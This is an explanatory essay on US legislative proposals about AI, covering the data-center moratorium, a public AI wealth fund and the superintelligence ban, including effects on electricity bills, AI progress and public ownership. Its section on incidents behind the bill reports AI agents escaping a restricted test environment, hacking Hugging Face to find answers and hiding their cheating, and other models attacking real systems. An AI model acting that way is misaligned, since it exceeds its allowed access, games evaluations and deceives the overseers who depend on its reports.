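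Even the MIT estimate is too small to make data centers the main reason for higher bills before 2025. Residential prices rose by 4.9% in the year to July 2026, more than twice the effect that the MIT study found over fourteen years. Data centers may account for a larger share of that rise than of earlier ones, because construction has sped up since 2024, when both studies end. The study that found falling rates warns that supply shortages could reverse its result.

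A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in Northern Virginia by 2025. It projects that the national increase will reach 12.3% by 2028. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because the wholesale price is only part of what households pay. About half of the extra money would go to the owners of plants that would have run anyway, so that half wouldn't pay for more electricity.

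*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, the projects would raise residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and transmission charges for the other 32%.

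That split matters because many companies have promised to pay for the grid equipment they need. More than 300 organizations have joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A company that pays for its own power lines protects its neighbors from only the smaller part of the cost. Anthropic has said it will also cover price increases that its data centers cause, but nobody has yet published household bills from before and after to show whether any of these promises work.

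Ocasio-Cortez wants companies to provide their own energy. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. But *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* (Rissman and Gimon, 2026) argues that data centers with private gas plants would still raise energy prices for everyone else. A data center that burns gas competes for it with households and other power plants, and if it stays off the grid, it doesn't help pay for the grid.

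CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study in which lower-income rural households carried a disproportionate share of the energy costs from data centers. The complaint that data centers raise bills does not describe the past decade well nationally, but it is a sound warning for regions where data centers are being built faster than power plants. A halt would keep new data centers from raising bills further, though it would not reduce demand from those already running.

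### Water, noise, land and subsidies

A data center's water use depends largely on how it cools its computers. Evaporative cooling uses up water, while a closed loop recirculates the same liquid and loses little of it but usually uses more electricity. The harm also depends on location, because a project that would make no difference beside a large river could strain a small town's wells in a dry county. Residents' objections are justified in some cases but not all, and residents need to know the cooling design and water source to tell which. The bill's quarterly reports would help, and Congress could require them without banning construction.

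Noise is a problem for a few people. Cooling fans run day and night, and generators can be louder, but the sound fades with distance. A minimum distance from homes, such as the 2,500 feet in Khanna's proposal, would solve most of the problem, and a county can impose one without waiting for Congress.

A resident of Howell Township may reasonably prefer fields to large windowless buildings even if the township would earn more in taxes, so statistics can't settle the argument over land. Communities already have some power to act on such preferences. More than 100 had passed their own moratoriums by March 2026, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that Microsoft and Google withdrew plans in 2025 after local opposition. The condition in the Sanders bill would give every affected community that power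 under federal law.

The complaint about subsidies is the most convincing and the one that most needs federal action. Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. The largest technology companies expected to spend at least $700 billion on AI in 2026, so they would surely have built most of these data centers somewhere without help. Tax breaks mainly affect which state a company chooses. If one state ends its exemption, a developer can go to another, but a federal ban on these exemptions would stop every state from offering them.

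The industry replies that data centers pay for themselves. In the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that US data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. "Supported" is a broad term that usually includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. The totals also don't show how many of those jobs would exist without the tax breaks. They do suggest that a complete halt would cost some towns a lot of revenue, which is a good reason to end the subsidies and let construction continue.

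### How much would it slow frontier AI?

AI developers can make progress by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. A construction halt would mainly affect the first, so how much it would slow AI depends on how fast computing power is growing and how fast algorithms are improving.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms let a developer match the previous year's result with about a sixth of the computing power. Multiplying the 2.5-fold growth in chips by the sixfold gain from algorithms gives about 15-fold growth a year in what researchers call effective compute.

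Suppose a moratorium froze computing power for a year while algorithms improved as usual. Effective compute would grow 6-fold instead of 15-fold. Because this growth compounds, the way to compare the two is with logarithms:

ln 6 / ln 15 = 1.79 / 2.71 ≈ 66%

During a one-year halt, developers would make about 66% of a normal year's progress, or eight months' worth, and end about four months behind where they would otherwise have been. If growth then returned to its old rate, they would stay four months behind. A three-year halt would put them about a year behind.

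This illustration rests on rough assumptions. It assumes that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, that the freeze is complete from the first day, and that algorithms keep improving at their usual rate. It also uses a worldwide figure for chip sales as a stand-in for the computing power of leading American developers, which may be growing faster or slower.

That assumption about algorithms may well be wrong. Researchers find better methods by training models and comparing the results, and some methods prove their worth only on large models. If they need more computing power each year to keep finding improvements, a freeze would slow algorithmic progress too. Let *s* be the share of that progress that depends on growing compute. Developers would then make (1 − *s*) × 66% of a normal year's progress:

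| Share of algorithmic progress that needs more compute | Progress in a frozen year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 4 months |
| A quarter | 50% | 6 months |
| Half | 33% | 8 months |
| All | 0% | 12 months |

No one knows which row of the table is right. The bottom row is unlikely because researchers with a fixed number of chips could still test many ideas on small models, and they would have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research, which would protect the most advanced work but leave less computing power for ordinary users.

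Companies could shorten the delay in other ways. If they could still get half of the computing power they would otherwise have added, by replacing old chips or renting data centers abroad, compute would grow 1.75-fold instead of 2.5-fold. If the halt didn't slow algorithmic progress, the delay would then shrink from four months to about a month and a half. Companies might also use the halt to build power plants and order chips, then expand unusually fast once it ended. A delay of two to eight months for each year of the halt seems a fair guess.

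Whether a few months matter depends on how people use them. Purser asked what the politicians planned to do with the time, which the bill leaves unclear. It provides no money for research into controlling AI systems and sets no tests that a developer must pass before training a larger one. Its demand for product review could eventually lead to such tests, but only if Congress wrote them during the pause.

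### Could companies build elsewhere?

Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 over concerns about energy and land. Construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk. Purser expects construction to continue elsewhere in the same way if the United States stops building. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states are eager to host AI data centers, and forecasts show the Middle East's capacity growing from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts within five years.

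Singapore is an imperfect precedent because it is a small country that couldn't stop its neighbors from buying computers. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and the bill would use that advantage, through export controls, to prevent data centers from moving abroad. If the Commerce Department enforced the controls well, a company that couldn't build in Ohio would have trouble getting the same chips for a data center in Malaysia.

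The controls would also have drawbacks. Purser argues that the United States should save its influence over the chip supply for agreements on AI safety, and that long-lasting controls encourage other countries to develop their own chips, as China has done. A government that might accept international safety testing could refuse American rules about union labor and local planning. If it then bought Chinese chips, the United States would have less influence over what it built.

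### The case for leverage

Most people have no say in whether a company trains a dangerous model, and they may not hear about it until afterward. But a developer that wants to build a data center needs land, power and usually a permit, so residents can turn up at a meeting and stop it. Giella reported a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area. In The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, Sanders said the opponents include conservatives, progressives and moderates, who ask why they should help corporations owned by the richest people in the world.

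Some supporters want a halt mainly for the bargaining power it would give them. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control of AI. A company that dislikes regulation can now spend money on lobbying and hope that Congress does nothing. If construction stopped, it would lose money every month that Congress failed to act, which would give it a reason to lobby for a law.

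This is a strong argument, and it holds even if a halt doesn't slow AI very much. But the industry would push for the least expensive way to end the halt, which might be a simple repeal. Paying higher electricity prices would cost the companies far less than accepting limits on their most capable models. Supporters would first have to get the moratorium through Congress, then hold out for those limits after their neighbors' electricity bills had stopped rising.

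Local vetoes already give opponents some leverage without help from Congress. That leverage is easier to use for local goals than for AI safety. A town council can demand a quieter cooling system or a larger tax payment, but it has no practical way to check whether a company can control its models.

### Would China pull ahead?

On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy". He argued that it "simply means China is going to move quicker" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the Interior Secretary that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" (AM 590 The Answer, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

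A US halt would let Chinese developers catch up, though it wouldn't make them faster. On the simplest version of the calculation above, each year of the halt would shorten the American lead by about four months if China kept its usual pace. A short halt would have a small effect, but one that lasted until Congress had settled job displacement and climate change could erase a lead of a year or more.

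Ocasio-Cortez answered the objection at the press conference in March. She denied that the bill rejected science or American competitiveness, and said that "we can continue to develop and explore this technology" once companies were providing their own energy and had stopped taking a "free ride off of the American people", as Gizmodo quoted her. She did not address what China might do during the pause. Her conditions for ending it were also much weaker than the bill's, since paying for their own power would do nothing to make the companies' models safe.

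Sanders's office replies more directly that the export ban would stop "a global race" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. The ban might slow countries that depend on American chips, but it can't stop China from using its own. The bill's findings also weaken the case for acting alone. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favor of slowing down, but both men said they would want other countries to slow down too. The bill doesn't direct the president to negotiate with those countries.

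Warner's objection matters less to someone who thinks no country can yet control a superintelligence. If so, building one would be dangerous even if an American company did it first, and a few months' delay in the United States is worthwhile even if the American lead shrinks. The delay would be worth far more under an agreement that also bound China.

### Would it cause a recession?

In November 2026, the host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO asked Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers the next day would cause an immediate recession. Sanders answered that the companies "should have thought about that" before investing so much in a technology whose leaders call it dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*).

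Headlines overstated Sanders's answer. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026) presented it as an admission, but he agreed only that AI has a large effect on the economy, though he didn't dispute the forecast. The question went beyond his bill, which would leave existing data centers running and their customers paying.

A halt would still pose a serious economic risk. The $700 billion the companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 is roughly 2% of US economic output. Part of that money buys imported equipment or pays for projects abroad, so a halt would reduce American output by less than the full amount. But builders and electricians would lose work quickly, and falling technology shares would make many households poorer. Supporters can reply that the boom may end badly anyway. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects investment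 to fall and thinks the only question is how hard the recession will be. If he is right, stopping sooner would leave less money tied up in unfinished projects, though Congress would then have caused the downturn.

"Reap what you sow" is a poor answer because people who never chose to invest in AI, such as laid-off electricians, would suffer too. A recession could also bring forward the job losses that Sanders fears, since companies have done most of their automating during past downturns. He could better answer the objection by phasing in the halt or letting builders finish projects already under way, but the bill does neither.

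### One halt for many purposes

Purser called the list of conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argued that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also worried that a bill from Sanders could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. But the list helps hold together a coalition of unions, environmental groups and people afraid of superintelligence.

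But each of them also has a reason to prolong the halt after the others are satisfied. If Congress created a demanding system for testing dangerous models, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also settled job displacement, subsidies and electricity bills. A senator who cared only about safety might therefore vote against it. Purser wants Congress to regulate the models directly, by giving a government safety institute the power to evaluate frontier AI and by protecting employees who report dangers. Such laws would cover models in existing data centers, which the moratorium would not affect.

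## Why does the critique target billionaires, and what would public ownership change?

Sanders wants the government to regulate large AI companies and the public to own half of each one. He expects AI to enrich its owners, who will then use the money to keep the government from restricting them. Public ownership could give the government power to stop a dangerous project, but it would also give the government a financial reason to let the project continue. It would not make advanced AI any easier to control.

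### From ownership to political power

The critics name billionaires partly because so few people control the leading companies. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the eight richest Americans "AI oligarchs" and puts their combined wealth at more than $2.9 trillion, which exceeds that of the poorest 59% of households. Much of that wealth came from businesses other than AI, such as cars and online shopping. Control of the companies is more concentrated than ownership. Millions of Americans own AI stock through their pensions, but those who own Meta stock this way can't overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each.

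AI could also raise the share of national income that goes to owners. Suppose an insurer replaces claims staff who earn $10 million a year with an AI system that costs $2 million a year. The AI company receives $2 million, and the other $8 million goes to the insurer's shareholders as profit or to its customers as lower prices. If many employers did this and the workers couldn't find equally good jobs, people who live on wages would get a smaller share of the country's income.

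Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers demand for labor (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*).

It's harder to say which owners would gain. If AI companies compete on price, most of the savings will go to the businesses that use their products. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies the politics of AI, told the podcast ChinaTalk that "we don't actually know all that much about where the value goes". The richest tenth of Americans own most of the country's stock, so inequality could grow whichever companies profit, but Musk and Altman might not gain the most.

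Wealth can then buy political influence. Billionaires accounted for 19% of spending on federal elections in 2024, up from 0.3% around 2010, according to Truthdig's *Which Way, Democrats?*. In his Wall Street Journal op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders blamed Congress's failure to regulate AI on the industry's political spending, which he put at more than $185 million.

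Money is only part of why Congress has hesitated to regulate AI. Members also fear falling behind China and disagree about what to require. The richer side doesn't always win elections, either. Jacobin's *Democrats Are Losing the Billionaire Primary* (2026) reported that in August 2026, Republican super PACs and party committees had nearly three times as much cash as their Democratic counterparts, mostly from corporate and billionaire donors. Republicans still lost both chambers. Money probably has more influence over the details of a technical law than over elections, because few voters follow those details.

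Sanders also thinks the public already has a claim on the companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, he argued that the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compared this shared knowledge to the oil that paid for public funds in Norway and Alaska, and said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should no longer dictate AI's future.

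Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute replies that those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The comparison also doesn't explain why the public should get half, or why a chipmaker that never copied a book should pay at the same rate as OpenAI. If the companies stole writers' work, the writers have a better claim to compensation than everyone else. A simpler argument for a public fund is that people will need another source of income if AI replaces their wages.

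### How the stock tax would work

Sanders introduced his plan in the U.S. Senate as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robots, or AI models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The threshold depends on revenue, so a company losing money would still have to pay.

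The company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The rule applies separately to each class of share, so the Treasury would get half the votes even at a company like Meta, where some shares carry more votes than others.

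Here is what would happen to a company worth $500 billion with a billion shares:

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Value of each share | $500 | $250 |
| Private owners' total | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| Treasury's total | $0 | $250 billion |
| Founder who began with 10% | $50 billion | $25 billion |

Public ownership would leave the company with the same staff, computers and cash, so in principle its total value would stay the same. In practice, its value might fall because investors would expect the government to put other goals ahead of profit.

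The shares would go into a public fund, and each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value, minus its running costs. For this company's shares, 5% is $12.5 billion, or about $37 per American. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the stakes in all the companies would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone more than $1,000 a year.

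It isn't clear where the cash would come from. The fund wouldn't sell its shares. According to Mollenkamp, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Dividends also go to the other shareholders, so the company in the example would have to pay out $25 billion a year, or 5% of its value, for the fund to receive $12.5 billion. Big technology companies typically pay less than 1%. At 1%, the whole $7 trillion fund would bring in about $200 per person a year.

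Most of the fund would also have to come from companies other than the best-known AI developers. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to the Associated Press (2026), so a 50% stake would make up only about 7% of the fund. Chipmakers and cloud companies would presumably supply much of the rest.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public wouldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But the annual payments would shrink in a crash, and pension funds that own AI stock would lose half the value of those holdings as soon as the tax took effect.

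Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, a company would owe more stock whenever it issued shares to investors or employees. If the company in the example sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the Treasury another $10 billion worth. That would cost the existing private owners about $5 billion. Companies could borrow instead, but raising money for the largest AI projects would be more expensive.

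Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising profits, which they couldn't do after a separation. Losing that money might slow frontier AI more than anything the public's directors did. But 90 days is far too short to divide companies of that size, and it's unclear whether a search engine that runs on AI would count as an AI business.

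### Who would control the votes?

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, publish their votes and own no stock in the companies they oversaw.

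The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose for company boards would have to pursue the same goals, even at other shareholders' expense. "Public safety" could cover loss of control, but the bill doesn't specifically mention that danger or rank the goals. Sanders promises a commissioner with "AI safety expertise" in his summary, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so an executive who had left an AI company two years earlier could qualify.

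Sanders described "equal representation" on each board, which would let the public's directors block decisions but not make them alone. The bill could give the commission much more power, because it would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allowed. At most large US companies, the side with the most votes wins every seat. Some investors always fail to vote, so half the shares would often be enough to choose the whole board.

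### Would public ownership make AI safer?

A board chosen by the commission could cancel a training run, require safety tests or replace a reckless chief executive. It could also act earlier than the product reviews in the moratorium bill would, because directors can see internal plans and records while a model is still in training.

A common owner could also ease the race between companies. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but an owner with half the votes at every company could slow them all at once. However, the bill bars the commission from voting in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when all the public's directors have the same goals. If a court did enforce it, a joint pause might be illegal.

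Leicht thinks government stakes in AI companies would backfire. If public revenue depended on OpenAI and Anthropic, he told ChinaTalk, officials would want those companies to keep the profits from AI and would write rules that helped them do so, at the expense of their competitors and customers. The government could avoid this by buying into many kinds of business, but it would end up with a rough copy of the stock market. He would rather use the corporate income tax, which already collects money from whichever companies earn it.

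Sanders's plan partly answers Leicht, since the fund would own chipmakers and data-center operators as well as developers, and its directors could put safety ahead of profit. But the fund's size worsens the conflict of interest. A 5% annual payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion, about 7% of current federal revenue. If the commission delayed a powerful new model and share prices fell, everyone's payment could fall too, and voters would complain to Congress.

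Norway, one of Sanders's examples, isn't encouraging on this point. Its government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has ambitious climate goals, yet Norway still explores for oil.

The government could have a veto without a share of the profits. The Trump administration took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government block certain decisions. The ChinaTalk discussion treated golden shares as another mistake, but Leicht's objection about revenue doesn't apply to a share that pays nothing. Congress could get much the same result without owning anything by requiring a license for the largest training runs.

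A small public stake without a veto might be worse for safety than no stake. Trump has spoken favorably of a public stake, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Sanders told the Associated Press that people like Trump and Altman might offer 5% of profits to "buy off the public". Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse a dangerous development, but a share of the profits alone would only give people a reason to welcome it.

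### Does concentrated power lead to loss of control?

Sanders often treats oligarchy and loss of control as parts of the same problem. In the Wall Street Journal, he cited Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, then argued that billionaires shouldn't be free to rush ahead without democratic accountability.

Both dangers involve people who answer to no one making decisions for everyone. A few executives choose how much risk to take with systems that might escape human control. They would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else but gain far more than most people if things went well, so they may accept risks that the public would refuse.

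That is a good reason to let outsiders say no, but it doesn't follow that a different owner would build a safer system. Whoever owns the laboratory, nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI system far more capable than people will keep obeying them. A public laboratory could fail at this too. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and officials had kept a known design flaw from its operators. Voters might even press a public laboratory to go faster to get new medicines, larger payments or a lead over China. A worker-run laboratory could also fail if its staff trusted their own methods too much.

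Competition can also push cautious owners to take risks. Sanders pointed out that Musk joined a 2023 call for AI laboratories to pause for six months. Musk founded xAI the same year. An owner who expects a rival to build a dangerous system anyway may decide to build it first, and a government that owned half of the American AI companies could reason the same way about China.

In his op-ed on public ownership, Sanders warned that AI smarter than humans might "function independently", then said in the next paragraph that the question was who would "own and control that future". But if nobody can control the system, it hardly matters who owns it. Ownership matters most if researchers solve the control problem, because a few people could then command an extremely powerful and obedient system.

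Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Governments could supervise advanced AI more easily if only one or two laboratories were allowed to build it, but whoever ran those laboratories would have enormous power. Sanders's commission raises a similar concern because seven political appointees could end up choosing the boards of nearly every major AI company in the country.

### How far did the language spread?

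Attacks on billionaires became common among Democrats, including moderates, in 2026. *Democrats Finally Ran as Economic Populists* (Abbott and DeVeaux, 2026), an article for The Nation, analyzed the campaign websites of more than 6,000 Democrats who ran for Congress between 2010 and 2026. The share who mentioned billionaires rose from 12% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. Over the same two years, the share who mentioned corruption rose from 18% to 39%, and the share who mentioned monopolies rose from 6% to 19%.

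Abbott and DeVeaux also built a model to find sentences that blamed economic elites rather than only attacking Trump or Republicans. Among Democrats who won, newcomers used about 93 such sentences per 1,000 and incumbents about 36, so most of the change came from new candidates. The more populist candidates did not appear to do better than the others. Abbott and DeVeaux had reason to hope they would, because their organization, the Center for Working-Class Politics, has spent years urging Democrats to campaign this way.

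The change was even larger in Senate races. In *Don't Let Centrists Rewrite History. Democrats Ran Against the Billionaires*, Blanc (2026) found the word "billionaire" or "billionaires" on 25 of 32 Democratic Senate campaign websites, up from 6 of 32 in 2024.

Much of this language had nothing to do with AI. A candidate who attacks billionaires may be thinking of landlords, drug companies or campaign donors. Political ads give a better idea of AI's place in the campaign. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for governor or federal office in which Democratic campaigns used paid messages about holding technology companies accountable. It estimated spending on ads about tech accountability and AI at $60 million, a small part of the billions that campaigns spend in a midterm year. The group, which campaigns against big technology companies, says Democrats and their allies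 ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, but that is a narrower category than ads about tech accountability and AI.

Data centers were the most visible AI issue. More than 700 candidates ran digital ads about them, according to *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who said in a victory speech, "I do not work for data centers." Tech Oversight found that the most common messages connected Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself, but much less often.

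The Democratic Party's policies changed less than its language. In September, Winsor wrote in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (2026) that Democrats had no recognizable platform on AI and Big Tech, with the partial exception of data centers. Jacobin's *Anti-Billionaire Rhetoric Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar gap on economic policy among 73 Democratic nominees in competitive races; 43 wanted the rich to pay their fair share, but only 12 supported Medicare for All. Sanders's stock tax has even less support in Congress. BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor.

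## How did loss of control enter Sanders's programme?

Sanders's first major document on AI, in October 2025, was about jobs and didn't mention loss of control. In the following months he warned that AI might escape human control, usually alongside longer arguments about work and billionaires. He made loss of control his main subject after AI models broke into real companies' computer systems in summer 2026. By September he and Greg Casar were sponsoring the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is almost entirely about loss of control. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Its wording is so broad that it might also ban the best models already in use.

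### How his emphasis changed

Soon after the HELP report came out, Sanders began talking in public with people who feared something worse than unemployment. In November 2025 he discussed AI with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. But in an interview covered that month in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns AI spells 'crazy' implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), he spoke about warfare, power and relationships, and predicted robotic soldiers. Obedient robot soldiers are dangerous because of the people who command them, so this was still a warning about who controls AI.

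Sanders wrote in the Guardian that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in controlling the planet. He listed this fear last, after concerns about the economy, politics, warfare, emotional wellbeing, the environment and education, and introduced it with the word "further", as an addition to a case he had already made.

In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers train a model until it behaves well but don't design its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behavior during training. It argues that a system much smarter than people might then pursue a goal nobody intended, and people could not stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of such systems.

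Sanders's meeting with the experts is weak evidence that they influenced him, because politicians often seek out experts they already agree with. His later ban closely resembles their demand, but he had already described the danger in the Guardian, so they can't have given him the idea. They may have persuaded him to take it more seriously.

The data-center bill followed in March. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), opens with industry leaders' warnings of catastrophe, but even these start with jobs. It quotes Elon Musk's prediction about jobs before his remark that AI is like "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei on the loss of entry-level office jobs before the "almost unimaginable power" that humanity is about to receive. The sponsors also wanted to block chip exports to countries without laws against "existential risks". In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie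 Sanders, he also put the economy first, saying that billionaires were making decisions that would reshape "our economy, our democracy and the future of humanity".

The change wasn't steady. When Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced his public wealth fund in June, his office's statement listed jobs, privacy and mental health as the things AI threatened. A fund that pays dividends is easier to sell as an answer to lost wages than to human extinction, so he may have chosen the threats that suited the bill.

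The September bill shows a clearer break. Sanders and Casar's summary contains nothing about wages, electricity bills or public ownership. What Sanders was willing to leave out is better evidence of a change in priorities than the order of topics in a speech. He still targeted billionaires, however. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". He had previously warned that billionaires would take people's jobs and money, and now he added that they might get everyone killed.

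He then tried to win over other politicians. In the weeks around the bill's release, he hosted an expert briefing for other senators and attended an AI conference that also drew Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, Fortune reported. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

In his December speech, Sanders again discussed the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's wellbeing before human survival. The order had hardly changed since the Guardian op-ed, but this time the last item was the one he feared most. According to Giella, he said that he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people and saw "a real possibility" that it could escape control and threaten humanity's existence. He asked Congress for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

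### The incidents behind the bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The case they stressed most involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. During a safety exercise, the agents escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. Axios reported that they also tried to hide their cheating. Sanders's office said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

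The sponsors described all of these incidents as AI "escaping human control", which fits some better than others. Anthropic's models were taking part in security tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

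The incidents show that leading companies can fail to contain the models they already have. None of the models involved was a superintelligence, and the incidents don't show that people will be unable to stop a future one. The two-week delay is the most worrying part, because a more capable system could do far more damage in that time.

Sanders's office also pointed out that people had recently used AI to create new viruses. This is a danger of misuse, which can arise even if the AI system does exactly what its user wants. A pause on more capable models might reduce the dangers of both misuse and loss of control, but a company could solve one without solving the other.

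The sponsors then held the companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate and safeguards were not in place. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay release if its models outpaced its safeguards. Each company could decide for itself whether those conditions had been met, so it might never have to act on its promise. The bill would give that decision to the government.

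### Support from inside the companies

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, also supported the bill and considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

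Unlike the chief executives whose predictions Sanders had quoted before, engineers who ask the government to ban what their employer is mainly trying to build aren't trying to impress investors, and they may be putting their careers at risk. But the named endorsers are a tiny fraction of the industry's staff, and people who sign a public statement are rarely typical of their colleagues. Their support shows that some people who know the technology well have this fear, but not how many do.

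### What the bill would do

The sponsors released the full bill on September 23. It would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first covers systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which could include overthrowing the US government. A system could meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, an AI that was very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else might still be able to overthrow a government.

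The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including these:

- The ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.
- The ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.
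- The ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- The ability to deceive humans.
- The ability to modify its own functions.

The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics. It would apply to public products and to models used only inside a company, which the data-center bill did not cover.

The temporary pause, which is separate from these permanent bans, would start immediately and apply to systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. The European Union uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. By most outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, so the pause would cover models well behind the frontier.

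The threshold would also become less useful over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a paused 10²⁵-operation model a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, without reaching the threshold. The list of characteristics might still cover the new model, because it is based on what a system can do.

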